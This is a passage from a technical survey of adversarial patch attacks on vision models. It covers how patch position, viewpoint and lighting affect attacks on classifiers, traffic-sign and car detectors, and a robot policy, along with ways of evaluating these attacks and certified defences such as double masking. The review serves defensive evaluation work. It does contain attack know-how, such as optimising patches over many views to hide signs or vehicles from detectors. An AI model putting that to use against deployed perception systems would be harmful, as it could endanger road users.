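Karmon and colleagues, who had already fooled a network with patches in the corners of images, also tested how much position matters. They moved their 14 universal patches across 100 images in steps of two pixels. On average, the network misclassified the image in 97% of the positions, and in 83% it gave the target label with a confidence of at least 0.9.

Those patches contained pixel values far outside the range of a real image. Karmon and colleagues compare this noise to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. For patches with valid pixel values, they report results only for the bottom right corner. The sweep therefore shows that an extremely strong patch works almost anywhere, but it gives little evidence about patches that an attacker could print or display.

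Their patches for single images behaved very differently. If they moved one by a single pixel, the network returned to the original label with high confidence. A shift of one pixel hides almost exactly the same part of the image, so the label changed because the pattern itself stopped working, not because of what the patch covered. A map made by covering regions can't show this kind of dependence on position.

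Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, searched for effective patch positions away from the object. They attacked small networks that classify 32 × 32 images, using 8 × 8 patches that could not touch the central 10 × 10 pixels. They optimised each patch for one image and counted any wrong label as a success. At every step, they checked whether moving the patch two pixels would increase the network's loss, and moved it if so.

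On German traffic signs, the network's error rate was 2.7% without a patch and 12.5% with patches at a fixed position near the top left corner. It rose to 95.4% with random positions and 98.8% with the full search. On CIFAR-10, even the fixed position gave an error rate of 99.9%, so a better position could add at most 0.1 percentage points.

Rao and colleagues attacked every image 33 times and counted an error if any attempt worked, so even random placement was a search over up to 33 positions. If each attempt had only a 9% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 96% of the time. The jump from 12.5% to 95.4% with random positions therefore shows that nearly every sign has a vulnerable position somewhere outside the centre, but not that a typical position is vulnerable. The step-by-step search added only another 3.4 points.

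### Training against patches that move

Rao and colleagues also trained networks on patched images to test whether training against badly placed patches makes a network more robust. The table shows the error rates (%) under their strongest attack, which searches for the patch's position.

| Patches used in training | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Random noise at random positions | 79.9 | 99.9 |
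| Adversarial, at one fixed position | 93.9 | 85.1 |
| Adversarial, at random positions | 16.4 | 63.3 |
| Adversarial, one random direction tried per step | 10.4 | 62.8 |
| Adversarial, all four directions tried per step | 10.6 | 45.1 |

Training on squares of random noise helped very little. A network can learn to classify partly covered images and still be vulnerable to an adversarial patch in the same place, so the content of the patch must matter.

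Testing patches in only one position can make a vulnerable network look almost immune. The network trained on patches at a fixed position had an error rate on traffic signs of only 3.0% when the patch appeared in that position, but 93.9% when the patch could move.

Training with a position search gave the lowest error rates in the table but also used more computation. When Rao and colleagues allowed every method 50 runs of the network per attack, training at random positions did best on CIFAR-10, with an error rate of 35.7% compared with 56.5% and 62.8% for the two searches. The extra runs were more useful for improving the patch's content than for moving it. On traffic signs, the search that tried one random direction per step still did best, with an error rate of 10.4% compared with 20.0% for random positions. Training with a position search did not make either network less accurate on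 unpatched images.

Patch position mattered more after networks were trained on adversarial patches. Rao and colleagues drew heat maps of where their attacks ended up. A patch at nearly any position in the image could cause errors in a normally trained network, but attacks on the patch-trained networks had to find specific positions.

### When only the position can change

An attacker who can't design the pattern can still choose where to put it. In *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023) used ready-made patterns such as cartoon stickers and optimised only their position and rotation. They learned where stickers tend to work on one network, then refined the position by querying the network under attack.

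On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 68.8% to 27.5%, so the stickers made it misclassify about 60% of the images it had classified correctly without them. The table of ImageNet results has no row for random placement, so it doesn't show how much of the drop is due to the search.

Their face recognition experiments come closer to controlling for content, because one of the patterns was random noise that nobody had optimised. After the search, every pattern, including the noise, fooled each of five networks on at least 29.9% of the faces. An ordinary square can therefore fool a network on a considerable share of faces if it is well placed. They also kept the patterns off the facial features so that the face would still pass a check for a live person. Covering the nose may be effective, as it seemed to be for VGG-Face, but an attack can succeed without it.

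Wei and colleagues examined 100 faces and found that the vulnerable positions formed clusters that partly overlapped between networks, but a map from one network was a poor substitute for testing another. Positions learned on the FaceNet network worked for 72.6% of the faces on FaceNet, but for only 12.7 to 52.4% on the other four networks. Refining the positions by querying those four networks raised the success rates there to between 53.2 and 96.2%.

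### Attention maps and recent attacks

Recent attacks often use a map to choose the patch's position, but few of the papers measure how much the map contributes. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) combines Grad-CAM with a measure of how visible a change would be, to hide the patch from people. Its patches cover 14% of the image and make the classifier output the target label on at least 99.1% of ImageNet images, so a better position could hardly raise the success rate.

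*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested its placement rule on OpenVLA, the robot policy that proved sensitive to background textures in an earlier test. The attacker watches the start of a task, finds the part of the camera image where the policy's attention responds most strongly to the words of the instruction, and puts a 42 × 42 pixel patch there. On ten simulated tasks, patches placed this way consistently caused more failures than randomly placed ones.

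This extends the evidence for placement maps beyond classifiers, but the evidence is limited. Wang and colleagues give no overall figure for the gain and leave comparisons with stronger placement rules to future work. They optimised the patch's content after choosing its position, so the attention map may have identified places where optimisation works well rather than places where hiding the scene does harm. The optimisation aimed partly to shift the policy's attention away from the objects named in the instruction, and a patch that starts at the peak of attention may do this more easily. Their success rate also includes tasks the policy would have failed without a patch, although this affects both placement rules.

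The choice of attention map made a modest difference. After 30 frames of observation, the attack caused failures in 81.0% of attempts when it used the attention from the last frame, and in 77.7% when it used the average over all 30.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the strength of the patches. A patch succeeds if the evidence it hides, $r$, and the evidence it adds, $a$, together exceed the margin $m$. Suppose $r$ is $r_1$ at a random position and $r_2$ at the position chosen by a map, and $a$ is the same at both. The gain from using the map is then the share of images with a margin between the two thresholds,

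$$P(a + r_1 \le m < a + r_2).$$

If $a$ is very large, hardly any image has a margin that high, so the patch works in both places. This fits the out-of-range patches of Karmon and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 results of Rao and colleagues, and the top group of labels in the saliency test. If $a$ is very small, the patch can fail in both places, so a better position makes little difference. A map should therefore be most useful for patches of medium strength.

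The PatchMap results are consistent with this. Across the networks and patches in the table, using the object map to place patches instead of placing them at random raised the success rate by an average of 5.2 points for 50 × 50 patches and 2.8 points for 25 × 25 patches. Both gains are about 13% of the success rate at random positions. The smaller patch also hides less of the object, so patch size affects $r$ as well as $a$. For ResNet-50, the average gain in points was the same with standard training as with training on attacked images. But the version trained on attacked images was harder to fool, so its gain was a larger share of the success rate at random positions, 20% compared with 14%.

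Whether the attacker can adapt the pattern matters too. If the pattern is fixed, as in PatchMap and the sticker attacks, the attacker can choose only the position, and searching for a good one can more than double the success rate. If the attacker can optimise the pattern for a particular image or position, the optimised pattern can make up for a position where there is little for the patch to hide. On the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, patches made for single images caused an error rate of 99.9% even at a fixed position, while a universal patch caused 74.8%.

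The attacker's goal should also affect the results, because hiding the object doesn't favour any particular target label. The choice of target can affect the success rate far more than using a map does. With valid pixel values, Karmon and colleagues' "baseball" patch succeeded on 98% of banana images, and their "volcano" patch on 6%. The gains in the targeted saliency test were no smaller than those in the untargeted PatchMap test, but the two studies also differ in their maps and patches. PatchMap stores the network's predicted label for every patch position, so rescoring the same runs for the target label could isolate the effect of the goal.

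The evidence on architecture is weaker. In the ImageNet test by Wei and colleagues, stickers caused four convolutional networks to misclassify 60 to 74% of the images they had classified correctly, compared with 21% for a standard vision transformer and 31% for Swin, a newer transformer. Wei and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust to patches. But the search started from positions learned on Inception-v3, a convolutional network, and these may have been poor starting points for the transformers. The result also doesn't show whether a map made for a transformer would be more or less useful than one made for a convolutional network.

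### Separating hidden evidence from added evidence

A better experiment would test a neutral square and an adversarial patch at the same positions on the same images. Let $m_0$ be the margin without any square, $m_n(p)$ the margin with a neutral square at position $p$, and $m_a(p)$ the margin with the adversarial patch there. The total effect of the patch splits into two parts:

$$m_0 - m_a(p) = \underbrace{[m_0 - m_n(p)]}_{\text{hidden evidence}} + \underbrace{[m_n(p) - m_a(p)]}_{\text{added evidence}}.$$

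Suppose a photograph of a dog has a margin of 5. Covering the dog's head with a neutral square lowers the margin to 2, and putting a patch there instead lowers it to −0.5, so hiding the head accounts for 3 points of the drop and the patch's content for 2.5. On the grass, a neutral square lowers the margin to 4.5 and the patch lowers it to −1, so hiding accounts for 0.5 points and the content for 5.5. The patch therefore lowers the margin more when it is placed on the grass, although a map made with neutral squares would rank the head above the grass. If the content had about the same effect everywhere, the map would rank the positions correctly.

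No fill is neutral for every image, so the evaluator should use several. One should be the patch's own pixels in random order, which keeps the colours but destroys the pattern. If the shuffled patch works as well as the original, its success doesn't depend on the pattern.

A second test can keep the patch from hiding any of the image. The evaluator adds a plain border to each image and puts the patch there. Comparing the patch with a neutral square in the same place isolates the evidence the patch adds. The border might confuse the classifier, so the test should include only images that the classifier still labels correctly with an empty border.

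The evaluator can then use one set of images to compare placement rules, including random positions, an object map, a gradient map, a map made with neutral squares the same size as the patch, and the best position. None of the placement comparisons above includes the neutral-square map, although that map measures hidden evidence most directly. The evaluator should use medium-strength patches, some fixed for all images and others optimised for each position, and score them both for causing any wrong label and for causing the target label. Margins of error should come from resampling whole images, not single positions.

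With fixed patches, this test would take much less computation than PatchMap. A 50 × 50 square moved in steps of 14 pixels has 169 positions on a 224 × 224 image. Testing three neutral fills and two patches on 1,000 images would take 845,000 runs, less than 1% of the number Kimhi and colleagues report. Optimising a new patch for every position would take far more computation, so that part of the experiment would have to use fewer positions.

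If the map made with neutral squares recovered most of the possible gain, evaluators could find the dangerous positions without making any adversarial patches. If it recovered no more than the object map did, they would have to search for those positions with actual patches.

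## Testing a patch under changes of viewpoint, distance and scene

Most of the placement tests involved pasting a patch onto a photograph and recording the classifier's output. The appearance of a printed patch on a real object changes along with the object's. When a stop sign turns away from the camera, a sticker on it gets narrower and loses detail, and when the sign is in shade, the sticker's colours darken. Success in one picture is therefore weak evidence that the patch will work from another position or in different light. Some views can also cause errors without any patch, as the pose tests showed, so an evaluator has to separate the patch's effect from the effect of the view.

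### Expectation over transformation

Attackers face the same problem, and Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the usual solution. Expectation over transformation judges a pattern by its average effect over a distribution of views, not by its effect in one. Let $t$ be a random change of view, such as a new angle, distance or brightness, and $y^*$ the label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the pattern $x'$ with the highest value of

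$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log p(y^* \mid t(x'))\big].$$

The original method also penalises patterns that visibly change the object, but a patch attacker can use any pixel values and so doesn't need this penalty.

This is the same kind of average as the robustness score, with the attacker's label in place of the correct one, but the logarithm makes the method favour patterns that work moderately well in every view. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a confidence of 0.9 in one view and 0.01 in another, while a second pattern gives it 0.4 in both. The first has the higher mean confidence (0.455 against 0.4), but the second has the higher mean logarithm (−0.92 against −2.36).

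Athalye and colleagues measured success as the share of random views that received the target label. They 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with adversarial surfaces and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of its photographs and gave another wrong label in 16%. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59%. The adversarial patterns covered the whole object, which gave the attack more surface to alter than a patch would. The 82% figure doesn't show whether the photographs that missed the target label were scattered across viewpoints or all came from one side of the turtle.

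### Four ways to test a patch

| Method | What the evaluator controls | What it distorts or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 2D overlay, pasted onto a photograph | Position, size and rotation in the image | How the patch lies on a surface and reflects light |
| Photographs of a printed patch | The patch and, with effort, the camera and lighting | Each picture is realistic, but the set covers few conditions |
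| Simulator | Viewpoint, weather, lighting and traffic | The place, which consists of artificial models |
| Reconstructed real scene | Viewpoint and distance in a copy of a real place | Fine detail, especially at a distance |

Many of these tests use object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object and label it. An attack can make a detector miss an object or detect one that isn't there.

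### Overlays on photographs

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) overlays patches more carefully, matching each patch to the perspective and lighting of the sign it covers. It does this for 14,651 traffic signs in real street photographs. The lighting step replaces each pixel value $P$ with $\alpha P + \beta$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, black rises from 0 to 0.1 and white falls from 1 to 0.6, which halves the patch's contrast.

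They compared this with a cruder test, which pasted a standard drawing of each sign onto random backgrounds. A 10 × 10 inch patch succeeded against the detector Faster R-CNN on 73.1% of the drawn signs but only 39.2% of the real ones. For another detector, YOLOF, the figures were 88.6% and 38.9%. The cruder test also did not predict which types of sign were most vulnerable. Leaving out only the lighting step raised the success rate by 14 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF, and lighting mattered more than perspective.

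Unrealistic rendering may not explain the whole gap. Hingun and colleagues made separate patches for the two tests, and a patch is probably easier to make for one fixed drawing than for many different photographs of a sign.

They conclude that patch attacks may be less of a threat than people had believed, but this depends on the size of the patch. On a version of the test with 100 types of sign, the small patch raised the share of missed signs by 11 to 18 percentage points for three ordinary detectors, while a pair of 10 × 20 inch patches raised it by 46 to 54 points.

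### Photographs of printed patches

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) collected 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, taken by 20 volunteers in public places. Each patch was meant to make a detector report a particular object, such as an apple. Patches made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended detection in 50% of digital overlays but only 17% of photographs.

Much of this drop is probably due to size. The overlays filled 5 to 25% of the image, while the photographed patches generally filled about 2%. Among patches that filled less than 10%, the success rate was lower in the overlays (7%) than in the photographs (15%). The rate of producing any false object still fell, from 80% in the overlays to 41% in the photographs, but even in this group the photographed patches tended to be smaller.

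The volunteers also took only 15 pictures of a patch from more than 45 degrees to the side. Braunegg and colleagues report that patches seen at these angles were the most likely to produce some false object, but 15 pictures are too few to establish this.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) covers the angles more evenly, with a planned series of photographs. It tested 30 patches at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles from −90 to 90 degrees and at five light levels. As distance increased, the patches weakened and the detector's average precision, a score that is higher when it finds objects correctly, rose from 60% to 85%. But the 540 pictures amount to only 18 per patch, and distance and light alone make 15 combinations before the angle changes. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) repeated its physical tests digitally and found that the patch had a stronger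 effect in the digital tests.

### Simulators

Two photographs of rival patches never have exactly the same angle and shadows. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) solved this in *PADetBench* by using CARLA, an open driving simulator, to repeat every view exactly. They compared 23 attacks on 48 detectors. An earlier CARLA benchmark, *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023), covered three attacks and three detectors.

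A simulator loses much of its advantage if the evaluator pastes the patch onto the finished image. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, that did this. The paper's own experiments instead rendered the patches inside the CARLA simulator, so that weather and nearby objects affected them. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset tool that also applies the same environmental changes to simulated attacks as to the rest of the scene.

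*ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) used a newer simulator to test patterns that cover a whole car. The table gives detection scores for the detector DETR, where 1 is perfect and 0 means it never found the car. RAUCA is a previously published attack.

| Car surface | Still camera, noon | Still camera, night | Flyover | Close orbit | Distant orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
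| Random pattern | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| ALLUDE's own pattern | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

Phute and colleagues conclude that their pattern works in all weathers but weakens when the camera moves. The random pattern, however, hid the car completely at night and in heavy fog, and almost completely at dusk and in moderate or heavy rain, so success in those conditions doesn't require an adversarial pattern. With a moving camera, ALLUDE's optimised pattern was never more effective than the random one. These results are another reason to include an unoptimised patch of the same size in any test.

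### AdvScene and the operational envelope

A simulator can't show how a patch would behave in a particular real street. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, reconstruct real places from photographs and test patches inside the reconstruction. Their aim is to measure a patch's operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which it succeeds:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta : S(\theta) = 1\}.$$

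Here $\Theta$ is the set of conditions under test, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds in condition $\theta$ and 0 if it fails. Each condition specifies the camera's position relative to the object, its orientation and its lens settings. $\Theta$ is a nuisance space, and the envelope is the part of it where the patch causes the error the attacker wants. The average success rate is the probability that the prior assigns to the envelope, so it can be computed from the envelope and the prior. The envelope also shows which conditions the attack succeeds in.

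The method has four steps:

1. Photograph the scene from many sides without a patch, and turn the pictures into a 3D model made of many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. This technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, can render the scene from new viewpoints.
2. Choose one view, called the anchor view, and obtain a patch made for it by an existing attack.
3. Add the patch to the model by recolouring blobs on the object's surface and adding new ones for fine detail. The method holds the new blobs close to the surface and penalises changes to the rest of the scene.
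4. Move the virtual camera, and record where the patch succeeds.

### The check against physical captures

Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects (three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder) and took about 305 photographs per scene. They estimated the camera position for each photograph of a patched object and rendered the same view with AdvScene. For comparison, they made a 2D overlay by warping the patch to fit the view. The attacks were targeted, and the classifier was a vision transformer.

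| Distance (m) | Angle from the front | Physical success (%) | 2D overlay (%) | AdvScene (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Under 15° | 62.57 | 50.02 | 58.55 |
| Under 1 | 15–45° | 30.22 | 57.66 | 31.71 |
| Under 1 | Over 45° | 0.19 | 59.85 | 0.00 |
| 1–3 | Under 15° | 60.71 | 44.47 | 63.74 |
| 1–3 | 15–45° | 48.96 | 47.19 | 53.40 |
| 1–3 | Over 45° | 66.89 | 55.60 | 61.63 |
| Over 3 | Under 15° | 24.70 | 13.89 | 42.17 |
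| Over 3 | 15–45° | 20.24 | 8.33 | 34.79 |
| All | All | 45.26 | 51.72 | 45.96 |

Agreement with the real patches was 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for the overlay, where agreement is 100 minus the difference in percentage points between the predicted and real overall success rates. In close views from the side, the real patches almost never worked, but the overlay predicted success in 59.85% of cases.

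The overall figures understate the errors of both methods, because overestimates in some rows cancel underestimates in others. AdvScene is off by an average of 6.3 points across the eight rows, and the overlay by 19.0. AdvScene is clearly better within 1 metre, but beyond 3 metres it overestimates success by 15 to 17 points and is less accurate than the overlay. Yuan and Zhang suggest that reconstruction and position errors matter more when the object occupies fewer pixels, and they base their main conclusions on near and medium distances.

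Equal success rates also don't guarantee that the real and rendered patches succeed in the same views. If the real patch worked in one half of the views and the rendered patch in the other half, the agreement between their success rates would be 100%, even though the rendered patch gave the wrong prediction for every view. Since the views are matched, the share of pairs with the same outcome would be a better test.

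The physical results also don't show a simple decline with angle. Beyond 45 degrees, the success rate was 0.19% within 1 metre but 66.89% between 1 and 3 metres. The table doesn't list how many photographs of each object these two rows contain, so different objects may dominate them. The low success rate in close side views might therefore come from only a few of the seven objects.

### Results in 59 object scenes and 28 driving scenes

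Yuan and Zhang then rendered 2,457 views in each of 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from many sides, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's driving data. They varied nine aspects of the view, one at a time. They plot success against each aspect and give no general cut-off angle or distance.

On CO3D, targeted attacks worked best near the anchor view and became much less effective as the camera moved around the object, changed its distance or turned away. Attacks meant to cause any wrong label, or to make the object disappear, worked over a wider range of camera positions but also weakened away from the anchor view. Rolling the camera had less effect, since it hardly changes how much of the patch is visible. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles.

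In the Waymo scenes, the envelope was lopsided. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, and the anchor view wasn't frontal, so only one direction of camera movement made the view of the sign more oblique. The two detectors tested, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, also had different envelopes for the same camera movements.

How an attacker makes a patch greatly affects its envelope. Patches optimised for the anchor view alone worked almost nowhere else. Expectation over transformation widened the envelope substantially when it included geometric changes such as rotation and scale, but hardly at all when it included only blur and noise. Targeted patches made for one scene also rarely worked on the same kind of object in another scene. This is consistent with the universal patches of Brown and colleagues, who optimised theirs over many images. A narrow envelope may therefore reflect a weak attack rather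 than a robust classifier.

The main limit of AdvScene as a measure of risk is that it tests fixed, flat patches in mostly static scenes and doesn't re-optimise them in 3D. An attacker who used the reconstruction to optimise a patch for many viewpoints at once might make it work from a much wider range of positions. The tests also leave out changes in lighting, weather and motion blur, although Hingun and colleagues found that lighting had the larger effect.

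### Reporting an envelope

For each kind of attack, an evaluator should report a grid of distances and angles, with the success rate and the number of images in each cell. In the physical results above, the success rate is 62.57% for a camera that always views the object from the front at less than 1 metre, and about 22% for a camera more than 3 metres away that divides its time equally between the two angle ranges. The overall rate of 45.26% is too low for the first camera and too high for the second. With the full grid, readers can weight the cells by how often they expect each distance and angle to occur.

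Each cell also needs a baseline. Yuan and Zhang subtract the error rate without a patch from the rate with one and call the difference the attack gain. If a classifier fails in 45% of oblique views without a patch and in 60% with one, the gain is 15 points. If the patch never corrects an error, it causes failures in 15 of every 55 views that the classifier would otherwise get right, so the attack success rate is 27%. The evaluator should also report results for a plain or random patch in each cell.

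A success rate measured on few images is uncertain. If a patch fails in all 20 independent images in a cell, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Neighbouring frames of a video are not independent, so 20 of them give even less assurance. The evaluator should leave untested cells blank instead of counting them as failures, and should mark any cell whose renderings nobody has checked against photographs.

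For a moving camera, the order of the successes also matters. A patch that hides a stop sign in half of the frames may be harmless if the car detects the sign in the first half and keeps it in memory, but could cause an accident if it hides the sign until the car is too close to stop. A report on a driving system should show the envelope along the car's path, including the distance at which the detector first finds the sign.

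## Using occlusion tests to prove resistance to patches

Testing with actual patches can't prove that every attack fails, because a better patch may exist. Occlusion tests can prove this for some images if the classifier runs inside a procedure that compares its labels under different masks. The best-known procedure is double masking, from *PatchCleanser*. An evaluator checks each unpatched test image under pairs of masks. If the image passes, the procedure's output is guaranteed to be correct for every patch up to a stated size, regardless of the patch's content or position. The certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass.

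### A mask for every patch

Double masking needs a set of masks in which at least one hides the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be at least

$$m = p + s - 1$$

pixels wide. For example, take an image 32 pixels wide, a patch of 5 pixels and a spacing of 5, which requires masks of 9 pixels. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 8, so it hides any patch that starts at pixels 0 to 4. A patch that starts at pixel 5 is hidden by the second mask, which covers pixels 5 to 13. Six positions in each direction cover the image, which makes 36 masks.

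The masks are much larger than the patch. On a 224 × 224 image, a 32 × 32 patch covers 2% of the pixels, but with 36 masks, each mask has to be 64 × 64 and covers 8%. Using more masks allows each one to be smaller but requires more runs of the classifier.

### Two rounds of masking

The procedure has three steps:

1. Classify the image under each mask separately. If all the labels agree, output that label.
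2. If they disagree, find the most common label. For every mask that gave a different label, add each mask in the set as a second mask and classify again. If the label stays the same under all the second masks, output it.
3. If no label passes step 2, output the most common label from step 1.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a dog "cat". Most masks leave the patch visible, so "cat" is the most common label. One mask hides the whole patch and gives "dog", and another hides only part of it and gives "fox". The procedure then tests these two masked images by adding a second mask to each. The "fox" image's label changes to "dog" when the second mask hides the whole patch, so the procedure rejects "fox". The "dog" image keeps its label no matter which second mask the procedure adds, so the procedure outputs "dog".

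### Why the certificate holds

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the clean image, $y$ its correct label and $x'$ the same image with a patch. Let $x_{ab}$ be $x$ with masks $a$ and $b$ applied, where $a$ and $b$ may be the same mask. The image passes the test if $f(x_{ab}) = y$ for every pair of masks.

Let $h$ be a mask that hides the patch. The patched and clean images differ only inside the patch, so they become identical once $h$ is in place. This has two consequences:

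- **The correct label survives.** For every second mask $a$, $f(x'_{ha}) = f(x_{ha}) = y$.
- **Every wrong label fails.** If a mask $w$ leads to a wrong label, adding $h$ gives $f(x'_{wh}) = f(x_{wh}) = y$, which contradicts it.

The procedure therefore can't output a wrong label at any step. The labels in step 1 can't all be the same wrong label, because $h$ gives $y$. A wrong label can't pass step 2, because adding $h$ gives $y$ instead. If the most common label is wrong, the procedure never reaches step 3, because $h$ gives $y$, which differs from that label and passes step 2.

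The proof also holds against an attacker who knows the classifier, the masks and the procedure. But an image that fails the test isn't necessarily vulnerable, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the procedure's accuracy under attack. The test requires the correct label, so an evaluator can run it only on labelled images.

### What the guarantee covers

With a vision transformer and 36 masks, *PatchCleanser* certified 62.1% of ImageNet photographs against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its accuracy on unpatched photographs was 83.9%, close to the 84.8% of the transformer alone. Most earlier certified defences restricted the classifier to small squares of the image, as BagNets do, so that a patch could affect only a few of them. This also limited their accuracy. The best of them certified 26.0% of photographs and correctly labelled 54.6% of unpatched ones.

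Certification rates varied widely between categories. *PatchCleanser* certified every test photograph of African hunting dogs and hamsters, but only 4% of the photographs of Appenzellers, a Swiss dog breed. Larger objects were generally easier to certify, since a mask can cover a small object completely.

The guarantee applies only when the classifier is used with double masking. An attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs reduced an undefended transformer's accuracy to 0%, yet the same type of transformer, without special training on masked images, passes all the mask tests on 59.4% of ImageNet photographs. An image can therefore pass every mask test and still be easy to attack if the classifier sees it without masks. The tests don't measure the evidence that a patch adds, which double masking removes by hiding the patch.

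The same experiment shows how a certificate differs from an attack test. With the procedure in place, accuracy was 77.2% under a weak attack and 69.9% under a stronger one, which tried ten patch positions instead of one. An even stronger attack might lower accuracy further, but not below 63.6%, the certified accuracy on those photographs.

### Traffic signs and the weak centre

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied double masking to photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. They first tested a small convolutional network with a single mask in different positions. Its error was about 3% for masks at the border and 50 to 59% for the four masks over the centre, where a sign has its digits or symbol.

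This map gives an upper limit on the certified accuracy. An image fails the test if the network gets it wrong under any single mask, and the worst mask caused errors on 59% of the images, so at most 41% could pass. Only 1.7% did, because different signs failed under different masks and some failed only under two masks at once. None of the 651 speed-limit signs passed.

A weak centre also removes the guarantee against patches at the edge. Suppose the patch is in a corner of a 30 sign, and one of the masks in step 1 covers the digits. The network might then predict "80". Adding the mask over the corner hides the patch, but the digits are still covered, so the network might predict "80" again. The wrong label can then pass step 2, more because of the masks than because of the patch.

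To fix this, Saxena and colleagues trained the networks on images covered by random pairs of the same 36 masks. Half the time, they drew one of the two masks from the 16 nearest the centre. Training on these masks doesn't invalidate the certificate, because the proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained. The table shows accuracy in percent on 2,000 test images.

| Network and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, defended |
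|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, masked images | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, masked images | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

With normal training, the defence slightly lowered accuracy on patched images, because the networks made so many errors on masked images. Training on masked images raised ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0% and its defended accuracy under actual patches from 74.6% to 85.7%, but lowered its defended accuracy on clean images by 2.4 points.

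### Why a good average isn't enough

With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 single masks, so an image has to pass

$$\frac{36 \times 37}{2} = 666$$

tests. If the tests were independent and the classifier passed each one 99% of the time, it would pass all of them only $0.99^{666} \approx 0.1\%$ of the time. To certify 60% of images, it would have to pass each test 99.92% of the time.

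Real tests aren't independent, so the certified accuracy can be much higher than 0.1%. For example, an image that fails under one central mask will probably also fail under many of the pairs that include that mask. If the classifier failed every test on 1% of the images and none on the rest, its average pass rate and its certified accuracy would both be 99%. But if every image failed six or seven of its 666 tests, the average pass rate would still be about 99% and the certified accuracy would be zero. An evaluator can therefore learn little from the average pass rate about how many images can be certified.

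The four central masks are only a ninth of the set, but 138 of the 666 tests include at least one of them. An evaluator who wants to raise certified accuracy should therefore look for the masks and pairs that fail most often, even if the average is already high.

### How far the traffic-sign results go

The gain in certified accuracy is far too large to be sampling error, since an accuracy of 60.0% measured on 2,000 images has a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once, so the size of the gain may vary between training runs.

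The 85.7% figure is less reliable as a measure of security. The patches were digital, and each was optimised against the undefended network at one random position. They were also fairly weak, since the normally trained ResNet-50 still labelled 76.6% of the patched signs correctly without a defence. An attacker who optimises patches against the defended system might lower its accuracy on these images below 85.7%, but not below 60.0%.

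It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from using the defence's own masks. The normal training didn't hide any part of the images, whereas *PatchCleanser* usually uses Cutout, which hides random squares during training. On photographs of house numbers, Cutout alone raised the certified accuracy of a ResNet from 0.9% to 65.3%. Saxena and colleagues didn't test Cutout, but it might have helped with traffic signs too, because a few central digits determine the label for both house numbers and speed limits.

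They also do not report how many speed-limit signs passed after the new training. The other signs make up 67% of the test images, so a certified accuracy of 60.0% is possible even if no speed-limit sign passed. This matters because an attacker might want to make the network read the wrong speed limit. Results for each kind of sign would show whether the network had learned to use the visible parts of the digits.

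Better training helps less when the classifier already handles masks well. On ImageNet, Cutout raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0%, but a vision transformer's only from 59.4% to 62.1%. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) introduced a refinement called Greedy Cutout. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that one version of it reached 64.9% with a transformer.

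### Reducing the number of runs

Double masking needs only 36 runs of the classifier when all the labels in step 1 agree, as they usually do on clean images, and all 666 in the worst case. *PatchCleanser* measured an average of 672 milliseconds per clean ImageNet photograph, compared with 17 for the transformer alone. With only four masks, the time fell to 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. Four masks have to be 128 × 128 pixels each to hide every possible patch, so two of them can cover 63% of the image.

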